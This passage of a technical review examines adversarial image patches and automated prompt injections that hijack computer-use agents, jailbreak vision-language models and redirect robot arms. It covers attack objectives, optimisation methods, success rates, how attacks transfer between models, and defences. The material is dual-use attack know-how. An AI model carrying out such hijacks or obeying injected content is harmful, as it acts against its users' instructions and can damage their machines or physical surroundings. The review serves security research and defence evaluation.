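Before the screenshot reaches the model, a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons and lists them as text. Gradients can't pass through the parser either, so the researchers ran it first and optimised the patch on the annotated screenshot. This works only if no box overlaps the patch and the altered pixels don't change the boxes. The researchers checked both conditions during the search and never had to correct a violation. They also replaced the step that shrinks the screenshot with a differentiable approximation.

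Unlike Bailey's group, the researchers rounded the pixel values after every optimisation step. This didn't stall the search, probably because their optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, can change a pixel's value by about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale in one step.

Each target was a complete program in the format the agent's software accepts. One, 33 tokens long, fills the computer's memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website. Some earlier attacks only steered the agent towards a goal and left it to work out the actions. Aichberger's group found that an agent hijacked this way often failed to write a working program.

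The search used 12 everyday tasks, such as setting a timer, and 12 screenshots for each location, with another 12 tasks and 12 screenshots per location held out for testing. The desktop screenshots had icons in different positions, and the Bluesky ones had different posts in the feed. The table shows how often the model's reply matched the program exactly. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The ranges cover both locations and both programs.

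| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one screenshot | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One task and one screenshot | New tasks, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One task and one screenshot | Same task, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| All 144 combinations | New tasks and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| All 144 combinations | New tasks, new screenshots and a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

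A patch made for one screenshot was useless on any other, even though only the surroundings had changed. Using all the combinations solved this problem, but took 20,000 to 28,000 search steps instead of 600 to 3,000. In the new screenshots, as in the old ones, no icon covered the patch and the altered post came first in the feed, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user scrolls down.

An agent may also encounter the patch halfway through a task, when the model's input includes a record of its earlier actions. To test this, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, starting from an empty desktop, and inserted the patch once it had reached the site. At temperature 0, success on new screenshots fell from 100% to 67% for the memory program and 42% for the website. This is a large drop, although they describe the patches as robust to the change.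 Including longer task histories in the search might reduce the drop.

All these figures are text scores. The parser should accept a program that matches the target exactly, but the scores don't cover errors that occur when the program runs. The researchers also describe a possible worm, in which a hijacked agent shares the image so that other agents see it. They present this as a first demonstration but report no experiment in which an image spread.

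### One attack scored at three points

*AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, measures what the text scores leave out. The researchers tested 15 harmful objectives, such as copying private files, changing settings and stopping a service. They combined each objective with two web pages and four harmless user tasks to make 120 cases, then ran every case once on each of five models, for 600 runs. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines with no real user data.

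The patch was 700 by 500 pixels, and its pixel values could change by up to 32/255. The researchers optimised it on several screenshots and several wordings of the prompt, then put it on the page for the agent to find. They counted a text success if the model's output contained the whole target command, an action success if the parser's output would open a terminal and enter that command, and a full success if a program then detected the intended change on the machine.

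| Model | Target text produced | Accepted as the target action | Intended effect achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 (89.2%) | 80 (66.7%) | 67 (55.8%) |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 (83.3%) | 60 (50.0%) | 30 (25.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 (70.8%) | 52 (43.3%) | 17 (14.2%) |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 (79.2%) | 60 (50.0%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 (100%) | 30 (25.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 600 runs | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

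The choice of score reverses the ranking, so UI-TARS looks like the easiest model to attack when attacks are scored by its text and the hardest when they are scored by their effects. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes. The overall full-success rate is 20.3%, but the rate for the other four models together is 11.5%.

In 93 runs, the target text never appeared. Liu and colleagues attribute many failures to differences between the training screenshots and the live page, where the browser may crop, compress or slightly rearrange what the agent sees.

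The next drop, from 507 runs to 282, came from outputs that weren't the target action. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat the same action. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

The parser may not have caused all of this loss. The appendix describes the text score as coming from the live runs, but elsewhere the paper calls it an offline measure and reports cases that produced the target text offline but only a stray click online. If the 84.5% includes such cases, part of the drop to 47.0% comes from the patch working less well on a live page.

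The last loss, from 282 to 122, happened during execution. The agent typed into the wrong window, entered the command in the wrong place or performed steps in the wrong order. Sometimes the state of the machine prevented the action from having its intended effect. EvoCUA lost 52 of its 60 accepted actions at this stage, while Qwen3.5-4B lost 13 of 80.

An attack can succeed without interrupting the user's work. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to preparing the software installation the user had asked for. Checking whether the agent finished its task would not have revealed the attack.

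The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers optimised each patch on the same model they later attacked, and they controlled both pages (a project page on GitHub Pages and a local copy of a Chinese developers' site). They also knew exactly where the patch would appear. In a separate test, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions, so a different window size or a little scrolling might defeat it. Bailey's group had found that a patch has to be much larger to work in unpredictable positions. All four user tasks also required a terminal, so opening one was already normal for the agent.

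### One text for many agent tasks

Agents also read emails, documents and web pages as text. Prompt injection means planting instructions in such material so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested how well automated searches can write these instructions. For a single case, the search looks for the text x that maximises

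p(y | x, c)

where c includes the user's request, the available tools and the document that contains x, and y is the target reply. The universal version looks for one text that works in k different cases:

maximise p(y₁ | x, c₁) + … + p(y_k | x, c_k)

This is the Behaviour Matching problem with text instead of an image, except that the objective is a sum of probabilities. The gradient search, however, minimised the average loss, which gives more weight to the worst cases. For example, a text that succeeds 90% of the time in one case and 1% in another has a higher sum of probabilities than a text that succeeds 40% of the time in both, but it also has a higher average loss.

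The gradient search used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before and 15 tokens after a plain sentence stating what the attacker wants. That sentence changes from case to case, so the universal search produces a wrapper that can be reused for any request. The target reply was a sentence agreeing to the request, such as "I will add the meeting to the calendar". In a smaller test, this worked better than targeting the exact tool call. The tool call is a more direct target, but it is long and a single wrong character can break it.

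The other method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs no gradients. A language model (here GPT-5) writes candidate injections, a second model grades the agent's replies, and the search continues from the most promising candidates.

The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools. The researchers combined user tasks with attacker goals to make 80 test cases, and a program checked whether the attacker's action had taken place. They trained the universal wrappers on 18 cases and left the travel tools out of training.

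On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time when it searched separately for each case and 24.1% with a universal wrapper. The corresponding rates for TAP were 44.6% and 45.2%. A perfect search for each case could never do worse than a universal one, because it could always choose the universal text. The near-equal scores therefore suggest that the single-case searches found text well below the best possible. Hofer and colleagues think training on many cases helps a search escape poor local solutions. Each universal GCG run took 21.9 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for a single case.

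On the travel tools, the universal TAP wrappers still succeeded about 21% of the time on average across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, which implies about 42% for Qwen3-4B, close to its overall score. GCG's wrappers lost more of their effect on unfamiliar cases than TAP's did. Generalisation also depended on which model wrote the injections. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the universal score on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, but the single-case score fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%.

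GPT-5 was much harder to attack, with TAP succeeding less than 5% of the time. It often asked the user for more details before acting, which stops an attack that depends on the agent acting alone. But with four separately optimised wrappers, at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of cases.

Here too, an attack can be graded a success even though the attacker's action doesn't take place. TAP's grader judged only the agent's first reply. On Qwen3-4B, the action took place in just 52.3% of the cases that the grader counted as successes.

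### Encoding a robot's action

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket" and produces movements for a robot arm. An action is typically a short list of numbers for the change in the hand's position, its rotation and the gripper. The attacker's target is therefore a list of numbers, and the loss depends on how the model produces those numbers.

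Some models divide each number's range into small intervals and have a token for each interval. Their loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p(target token). Other models output the numbers directly, and their loss is the squared error (a − a*)², where a* is the target value. Squared error is smaller for near misses. If the target is 0.50, an output of 0.51 has a squared error of 0.0001 and an output of −0.50 has a squared error of 1. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the target token, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on neighbouring tokens or distant ones.

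In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply cross-entropy to a model's action tokens when they have access to its internals, and squared error to its final movements when those are all they can see. In both cases, they weight position most heavily, then rotation, then the gripper. A third kind of model starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement by following a learned direction at each stage. For these models, the attacker can match the directions instead of the finished movement.

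### Stopping a robot and redirecting it

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a particular task, but papers often report both as attack success. Han and colleagues made patches that look like ordinary pictures and are meant to make a robot arm hold still or move forward. They tested the patches on OpenVLA, an open model, in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks. Their main score is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. This failure rate was 23.5% with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture, 86.0% with a patch optimised without access to the model's internals and 100% with a patch optimised with that access.

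Only a second score measures whether the robot did what the attacker chose. The robot's movement matched the target in 82.0% of steps when the attacker had internal access and 67.3% without it, compared with 25.0% when there was no patch. The researchers conclude that the optimisation caused the difference, rather than the mere presence of a picture, but they report no test with an ordinary picture for this score. A real robot arm froze when a printed patch came into view and resumed its task when the patch was gone.

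An attack can also work without a target action. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch to push a model's internal activations as far as possible from their normal values. They tested it on five robot models, four of which they hadn't used in the search. Average task success fell from 93–99% to 24–50%, compared with 62–92% for a random patch. The attacker has some control over the failure, because the robot tends to fail with whichever object the patch is under, but the method doesn't determine what the robot does instead. When the patch was under the second of two objects, the robot still handled the first one correctly in 87–90% of failed runs.

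*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The user gives the robot one instruction, and the attack succeeds only if the robot completes a different task chosen by the attacker. In one real-world experiment, the user asked for a toy bee and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch.

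The targets come from the robot's own model, as in Prompt Matching. The model first performs the attacker's task with the attacker's instruction, while software records the camera images and actions. An optimiser then searches for an alteration to the same images that makes the model produce the same actions when it has the user's instruction. With changes of up to 8/255 across the whole camera image, this standard method redirected five models in 46.9% of runs on the object layouts used in the search and 43.2% on new layouts. Random noise almost never redirected the models.

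### Why recorded frames are not enough

A perturbation can closely match the recorded actions and still fail when the robot moves, because each action affects the next camera image. If every movement is 2 millimetres too far to the left, the error on each frame is tiny, but after 20 steps the hand is 4 centimetres from its recorded position. The recorded action for that step may then close the gripper on empty air. The robot needs an action that corrects its position, and the recording doesn't contain one.

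A low average error can also hide a mistake that makes the whole task fail. If the robot fails to grasp an object, perfect movements for carrying and placing it are useless, but they still lower the average. And since the same perturbation affects every step, a change that fixes the grasp can spoil the robot's earlier movement toward the object.

Ye and colleagues therefore run the robot during the search. In each round, they apply the current perturbation and record where the robot goes. They then give the model the unaltered images from that run with the attacker's instruction to find what the robot should do from those positions. They also compare the run with a successful one to find where the hand first strays too far, usually by more than 4 centimetres. The loss adds the squared average error at the last good position before that point to the squared average error at earlier positions.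 Squaring gives more weight to whichever average is larger, so the search can push the robot further without undoing its earlier progress.

| Redirection to the chosen task | Recorded frames, familiar layouts | Recorded frames, new layouts | Robot runs, familiar layouts | Robot runs, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 8/255 | 46.9% | 43.2% | 85.2% | 75.9% |
| Patch, about 3.5% of the image | 46.6% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 50.6% |

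The improvement is much larger for whole-image changes, which require control of the camera feed, than for patches, which an attacker could print. With patches, one of the five models did slightly worse than before. On the real arm, the printed patch redirected the robot in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the standard method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tests on one model measured the effects of the two changes to the search separately. With fixed targets, whole-image perturbations succeeded in 35.2% of runs on new layouts. Updating the targets raised this to 54.8%, and concentrating on the point where progress stopped raised it to 79.6%. The new search took about 89 minutes per task on this model, compared with 396 for the standard method, so more computation doesn't explain the gain.

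Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, limited the search to the first few frames of a run and kept the patch fixed afterwards. On LIBERO's longest tasks, which can last 520 steps, an earlier method, UADA, made the robot fail in 12.0% of runs with 10 frames and 58.5% with 40. Their own method, which draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, caused failure in 71.0% with 10 frames. A few frames can be enough to disrupt a robot, but redirection is more demanding because the robot has to get every essential step right.

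The user's wording is also part of the context, and Ye's group used only one wording per task in their search. When they rephrased the instruction, whole-image perturbations still worked in 81.2% of runs on familiar layouts, down from 85.2%. But on InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before acting, the success rate of their best patches fell from 72.8% to 19.6%.

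## Whether an optimised input works on other models

Most of the tests described so far measure whether an optimised input still works in a new context, which is separate from whether it works on a new model. An image x transfers to a new context c if M(x, c) ≈ B(c), and to a new model M′ if M′(x, c) ≈ B(c). Transfer to new models matters because an attacker targeting a closed model usually has to optimise the input on open models and then try it on the closed one.

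At its best, Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence attack succeeded on every new question, but the images never worked when transferred from LLaVA to BLIP-2 or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. In informal tests, the images that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't transfer to another model either.

They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, by minimising the sum

Σ [ L₁(x, c) + L₂(x, c) ] over all contexts c in C

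where L₁ and L₂ are the Behaviour Matching losses on the two models. The image produced the exact sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% of the time on InstructBLIP, so a single image can control two models. On BLIP-2, which the search had not used, it succeeded 0% of the time. The researchers had even picked the best of several runs by its loss on BLIP-2, which should have helped.

That loss did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which Bailey's group took as a sign that training on more models might work. But if the loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each required token rose only from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. Even at 5% per token, a model would produce a required 15-token sentence less than once in 10^19 attempts.

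### Larger groups of models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), including Bailey and Emmons, optimised images against larger groups of models. The target behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Their objective was the Behaviour Matching loss with specific texts as targets, summed over both requests and models. They used more than 40 open models, mostly from a collection called Prismatic, which combines a few image encoders and language models in many ways, so they could change one component at a time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the replies were.

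The researchers first optimised images separately on each of 30 models. Each image worked on its own model within 500 steps but had little or no effect on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did safety training of the language model. The researchers then optimised one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on new requests, but failed on every model outside the group.

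Optimising an image for eight models took about as many steps as optimising it for one. Schaeffer's group suggests that the search has too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with about 10^104 strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000. An image can therefore work on eight models without exploiting a weakness that they share with a ninth. The number of examples may also matter. Bailey's images were optimised over 52,000 questions and generalised to new ones, whereas no search here used more than eight models.

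The researchers next looked for transfer between models that started from identical weights and differed in one detail of their training, the case where transfer should be easiest.

- **More training data.** The attacked model scored about 87.5% with the image. Three models trained on the same data plus one or two further datasets went from about 15% without the image to between 40% and 60% with it.
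- **Longer training.** An image made for a model after one pass through its data still had some effect after 1.25 or 1.5 passes. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
- **A separate first stage.** A vision-language model has a connector, a small network that translates the image encoder's output for the language model. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model. Images did not transfer to a model trained this way from one trained in a single stage.

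Optimising an image on several of these close relatives at once helped a great deal. An image optimised on eight of the nine worked almost as well on the ninth as a direct attack would have. The exception was again the model with the separate first stage, on which the image had no effect. Similarity to the target therefore seems to matter more than the number of models, although Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no exact definition of "highly similar". The risk is greatest for a product built on a lightly modified open model, because an attacker can download the original and train close relatives of it.

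They claim only that a serious effort failed to find transferable images, not that none exist.

### Text prompts and sentiment images

Optimised text has a better record of working on other models. In the best-known case, Zou's group used GCG to find strings on open models, and some of them also worked on closed ones. However, Schaeffer's group points to later work that casts doubt on how general such strings are.

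The evil twins, garbled strings that reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt, also transferred. Melamed and colleagues took 100 of them optimised on Vicuna-7B and gave them to other models. GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original prompt, from 1 to 3. On Google's Gemini Pro, 75 of the twins got the top rating, compared with 63 on GPT-3.5, 62 on GPT-4, 54 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

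On Vicuna-7B the number was 71, fewer than on Gemini Pro. Many of the twins still contain recognisable words from the original prompt, such as "aerate soil", and a capable model can guess the request from those. This is a more likely explanation for the result than the twins exploiting peculiarities of Vicuna. These twins had also started from GPT-4's readable guesses. The rating is more lenient than the divergence used in the search, because a reply can answer the prompt well without resembling Vicuna's answers. Giving the models only the recognisable words would show how much the rest of each string contributes.

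Model size also affects transfer. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order, twins transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, and less well from smaller to larger.

Zeng and colleagues' GhostPrompt text forces a fixed reply whatever the picture. They also optimised it on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 together and tested it on models not used in the optimisation. It beat the other gradient-based methods on these models. In two of three comparisons, it also beat the two methods that use a language model to write prompts.

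Some images have also transferred to other models. Zhang and colleagues optimised images on one version of MiniGPT-4 to make replies positive, negative or neutral, then gave them to five other models. The table shows the percentage of replies with the intended sentiment, first for the unaltered images and then for the altered ones.

| Target model | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
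| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 15 → 32 | 12 → 43 | 73 → 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 7B) | 26 → 44 | 5 → 35 | 69 → 86 |
| LLaVA (Llama 2 13B) | 13 → 47 | 3 → 12 | 84 → 59 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 11 → 31 | 26 → 42 | 63 → 88 |
| GPT-4o | 28 → 23 | 5 → 6 | 67 → 83 |

Keeping the best of ten checkpoints inflates these figures, but most of the gains on the open models are too large to be explained by this alone. On GPT-4o, the positive images made replies slightly less positive, and the negative images had almost no effect. The neutral images worked better, but GPT-4o was already neutral two thirds of the time, and a perturbation that makes an image harder to interpret might also make replies blander. Zhang's group suggests that GPT-4o may process images in some unknown way before they reach the model, or use a different kind of encoder.

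These results are hard to reconcile with the failures that Schaeffer's group reported. The choice of measure partly explains the discrepancy, since a weak effect can change the tone of some replies but will never produce a complete sentence. Similarity between the models may also contribute, because two of the targets are other versions of MiniGPT-4. Neither fully explains why the positive images worked so well on LLaVA.

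### Two models that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a general explanation of when adversarial changes transfer between models. They argue that changes to a model's input can transfer, but changes to its internal representation, meaning the numbers it computes from that input, transfer only if the two models represent things in nearly the same way.

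Their simplest case is a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

so the two networks agree on every possible input. In particular they agree on an altered input x + δ, and an attack on the input does exactly the same damage to both.

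Now suppose that an attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The outputs become

first network: f(x) + w·δ

second network: f(x) + w·(Qδ)

These are equal only if w·(Qδ) = w·δ, which an arbitrary Q will not satisfy. For example, suppose the first network stores two numbers as (a, b) and outputs a, while the second stores them as (b, a) and also outputs a. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but does not change the second network's output.

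To find out how much of an attack survives on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging δ of a given length points in the same direction as w. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and a typical R is around 1/√H in size. More precisely, the average of |R| is about

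√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, a common size in models with about seven billion parameters, this is 0.0125. On average, the effect on the second network is about one eightieth as large as on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

By the formula, quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the average, so this decline isn't exponential in the number of dimensions, although the paper describes it that way. The chance of a strong effect does shrink exponentially, since the probability that |R| reaches t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 0.1 and H = 4,096, that is less than three in a billion.

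### Tests on real networks

Gupta's group trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, with different random starting points. For each attack, they took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single alteration that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. When they altered the pixels, other networks made the intended mistake about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. When they altered the numbers at an internal layer, the attacks worked on the attacked networks but much less often on the others. Alterations at the first layer transferred best, possibly because the networks still differed little there. Optimising on up to seven networks at once did not seem to help.

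In the next test, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model to make it comply with harmful requests, then tried it on other models that use vectors of the same length. They did this for eight models, with five random starts each. The soft prompts rarely had any effect on other models. They also varied a lot in how well they worked on the model they were trained on, which the researchers count as a limitation.

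Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it every 200 steps, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many of the soft prompts optimised on one of these models worked equally well on another.

They compared the models' internal representations with two measures. The average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the relatives and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the vectors, was above 0.99 for the relatives and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models. CKA therefore can't determine whether an attack transfers, because some independent models score nearly as high as the relatives. In the linear case, rotating one model's vectors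 leaves CKA unchanged but ruins an attack that depends on their exact directions.

The researchers ran GCG on pairs of Prismatic vision-language models, with no image, and tested the resulting strings on 14 others. A single string's success rate on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and it tended to be higher when the language model came from the same family. The image encoder made little or no difference. Images had not transferred at all between models of this kind, so the contrast between text and images holds within one collection of models.

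They also directly optimised the vectors that the language model receives from the connector, and these did transfer to other models. No two models represented ordinary pictures similarly in the connector's output, although models with the same language model represented them similarly again by its last layer. The connector therefore seems to be what stops images from transferring. This fits the earlier finding that images fail to transfer between models that differ only in how the connector was first trained.

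### Whether an image is like an internal representation

Gupta and colleagues conclude that images behave like attacks on a vision-language model's representations. They treat text as the model's real input and compare an image to a brain implant that changes the model's activations.

The comparison has a problem, because an attacker changes pixels and every model receives the same pixels. In the linear case, if an altered image shifts the first model's representation by d, it shifts the second's by Q⁻¹d, and both outputs change by w·d. The derivation therefore predicts that images transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function. When an image fails to transfer, the models must be computing different functions on that image, and the derivation doesn't explain why they would.

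The experiments with connectors offer a more direct explanation. Developers train connectors separately on ordinary pictures, and nothing makes two connectors treat an abnormal picture alike. But the same could be said of two classifiers trained from different random initialisations, and pixel attacks do transfer between those. The theory doesn't predict whether attacks will transfer between models of a new kind.

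The theory is also hard to reconcile with a result from models without a separate connector. According to Gupta's group, another team found that image attacks did not transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. The theory would predict some transfer if images are part of the ordinary input in these models. Gupta's group guesses that these models also represent images too differently, but it tested only models with connectors. The group also acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

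### Images with less freedom

If images fail to transfer because the search has too much freedom, restricting the search should help. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts it when optimising one image on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The search favours smooth patterns that still work after being moved, rotated and resized, and the loss rewards replies with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The target behaviour is again compliance with harmful requests.

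Each request also came with added text telling the model how to begin its answer, so the image was not the only influence on the answer. The table separates the effects of the image and the text for requests from AdvBench. It gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Plain request | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
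| Qwen2-VL-7B (used in the search) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text produced nearly all of the effect. On the other three new models, the image clearly contributed. This is the best evidence so far that an image optimised on one model can produce a specified behaviour on unrelated ones. GLM comes from a different developer, and the two other Qwen models were trained separately from the one used in the search. An image made with the older method from Qi's group left compliance on the new models about the same as without an attack.

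The restrictions seem to be responsible. Without them, average success on the four new models was 29.9%, only slightly above the 25.5% for the added text alone. With them, it was 40.2% using ordinary cross-entropy and 57.6% using the looser loss. The restricted images also contained patterns resembling letters, as Bailey's moving patches did. Cui and colleagues think that such patterns transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

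As with the evil twins, images optimised on a larger model transferred better, and smaller targets were easier to attack. Compliance is easier to produce than exact wording, and these results do not show that a similar image could make an unfamiliar model produce an exact sentence or follow a particular template.

### Specified behaviours on closed models

The same image had a smaller effect on closed models. Average compliance rose from 20% to 32%, with increases from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so any one of these increases could be chance, though all three together probably are not. These figures compare the full attack with the plain request, so some of the increase may come from the added text rather than the image. Cui's group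 also left out the most harmful requests and used milder added text than on the open models, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

This and the weak results on GPT-4o are modest evidence that an image can make a closed model produce a chosen behaviour. All four are older or smaller commercial models.

### Changing what the model sees

Attacks with a different aim have much higher success rates on closed models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) alter one picture so that a model describes it as another, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. For instance, a model describes an altered photograph of a duck as a rusty metal object half under water.

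Their search compares the altered picture x + δ with a real picture of the target scene, x_t, inside eight open image encoders. In its simplest form, the loss is

Σᵢ wᵢ [ 1 − cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_t) ) ]

where fᵢ is the output of encoder i and wᵢ is its weight. A further term compares smaller parts of the two pictures. To decide where to concentrate the changes, the researchers cover parts of the original picture and observe how an open model, Qwen3-VL, changes its description. They don't query the closed model until the final test, in which they ask it to describe the picture.

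The table gives the results for 100 pairs of pictures. An attack counted as a success if the model's captions for the altered picture and the target picture had an automatic similarity score of at least 0.3. The researchers also chose three keywords for each target and checked how many of them the caption mentioned or implied.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
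| Counted as a success | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| At least one keyword | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| At least two keywords | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| All three keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |

Many of the successes are therefore only loose matches. People agreed with the automatic score in 93.7% of 300 cases, so the captions do seem to have moved towards the target, but usually without much of its detail. Two earlier methods did about as well as the new one on GPT-5 and Gemini, with success rates between 81% and 96%, but reached only 9% and 20% on Claude. A version of the new method that queried the closed model itself 121 times per picture raised the success rates to 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini and 70% on Claude.

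Bailey's group had already distinguished Behaviour Matching from 2023 attacks of this kind. Those attacks change the information that a picture appears to contain, whereas Behaviour Matching hides an instruction in it. The group could not simply borrow the methods that made perceived content transfer, because those methods need a target picture, and no ordinary photograph makes every model answer in French. A real photograph of a rusty object, by contrast, makes every competent model describe a rusty object, so the encoders must all represent it in a way that leads to that description. Changing another picture so that eight encoders represent it more like the photograph is then likely to have the same effect in a ninth.

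The same difference may explain why a shared encoder helps in one case and not in the other. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports making a model describe a tank as an ambulance, and says that an attacker can prepare such a picture on an open encoder and use it against any system that contains that encoder. Every connector has learned to pass on ordinary visual content, including a false impression of an ambulance. Schaeffer's group found that sharing an encoder did not help an image produce compliance. Compliance presumably depends on how a particular connector and language model respond to abnormal vectors.

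A false description can still do harm. If an assistant mistakes a falling share price in a picture for a rising one, it will give wrong advice that an attacker can predict. But the model is otherwise answering normally, so the attacker can influence only answers that depend on the picture. An input can also disrupt other models without producing an outcome the attacker chose, as with the robot patch that made four unfamiliar models fail at their tasks. A high transfer rate on a closed model is evidence of a specified behaviour only if the test required that behaviour.

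## Defences and how they are tested

Many optimised images depend on exact pixel values, so the simplest defence is to alter every image slightly before the model receives it. Noise, compression or a little blur leaves a photograph recognisable but may break up a fine adversarial pattern. Bailey and colleagues tested random noise added to each pixel value and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, on images that force LLaVA to write a fixed sentence. Moving patches were the most robust and still worked after heavy noise or strong compression.

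Those patches often contain large features such as readable words, and the researchers think these features may control the model. A large word stays legible in a noisy picture. The test was preliminary and used a small set of instructions, and the search had not optimised any of the images to withstand noise or compression.

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences on the images that slant MiniGPT-4's answers: JPEG compression, random noise, and DiffPure, which cleans an image by passing it through an image-generating model. They also tried a patch similar to Bailey's moving patches. The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended sentiment.

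| Picture | Defence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 18 | 16 | 66 |
| Altered throughout | None | 44 | 33 | 70 |
| Altered throughout | JPEG | 23 | 10 | 63 |
| Altered throughout | Noise | 66 | 32 | 64 |
| Altered throughout | DiffPure | 23 | 11 | 72 |
| With a patch | None | 54 | 33 | 67 |
| With a patch | JPEG | 52 | 26 | 70 |
| With a patch | Noise | 55 | 32 | 69 |
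| With a patch | DiffPure | 25 | 18 | 68 |

Zhang's group concludes that all three defences block the original attack. The figures support this for JPEG and DiffPure, but noise left the negative slant intact and made the positive one more common. The patch kept most of its effect under JPEG and noise but lost most of it under DiffPure. A drawback of DiffPure is that it relies on pictures being similar to those its generator was trained on. The table has no row for unaltered pictures put through each defence, so it doesn't show whether the defences themselves change the tone of the replies.

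### Putting the defence inside the search

If a defender applies an alteration T to the image x, the defended model computes M(T(x), c). An attacker who knows about T will look for an image that satisfies M(T(x), c) ≈ B(c). An image optimised without T may fail simply because the search did not account for T, so its failure is weak evidence that no better image exists. A fair test therefore requires a new search with the defence in place.

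Some defences are random, and an attacker may not know the exact strength of others. Expectation over transformations deals with both by minimising the average loss over many possible alterations:

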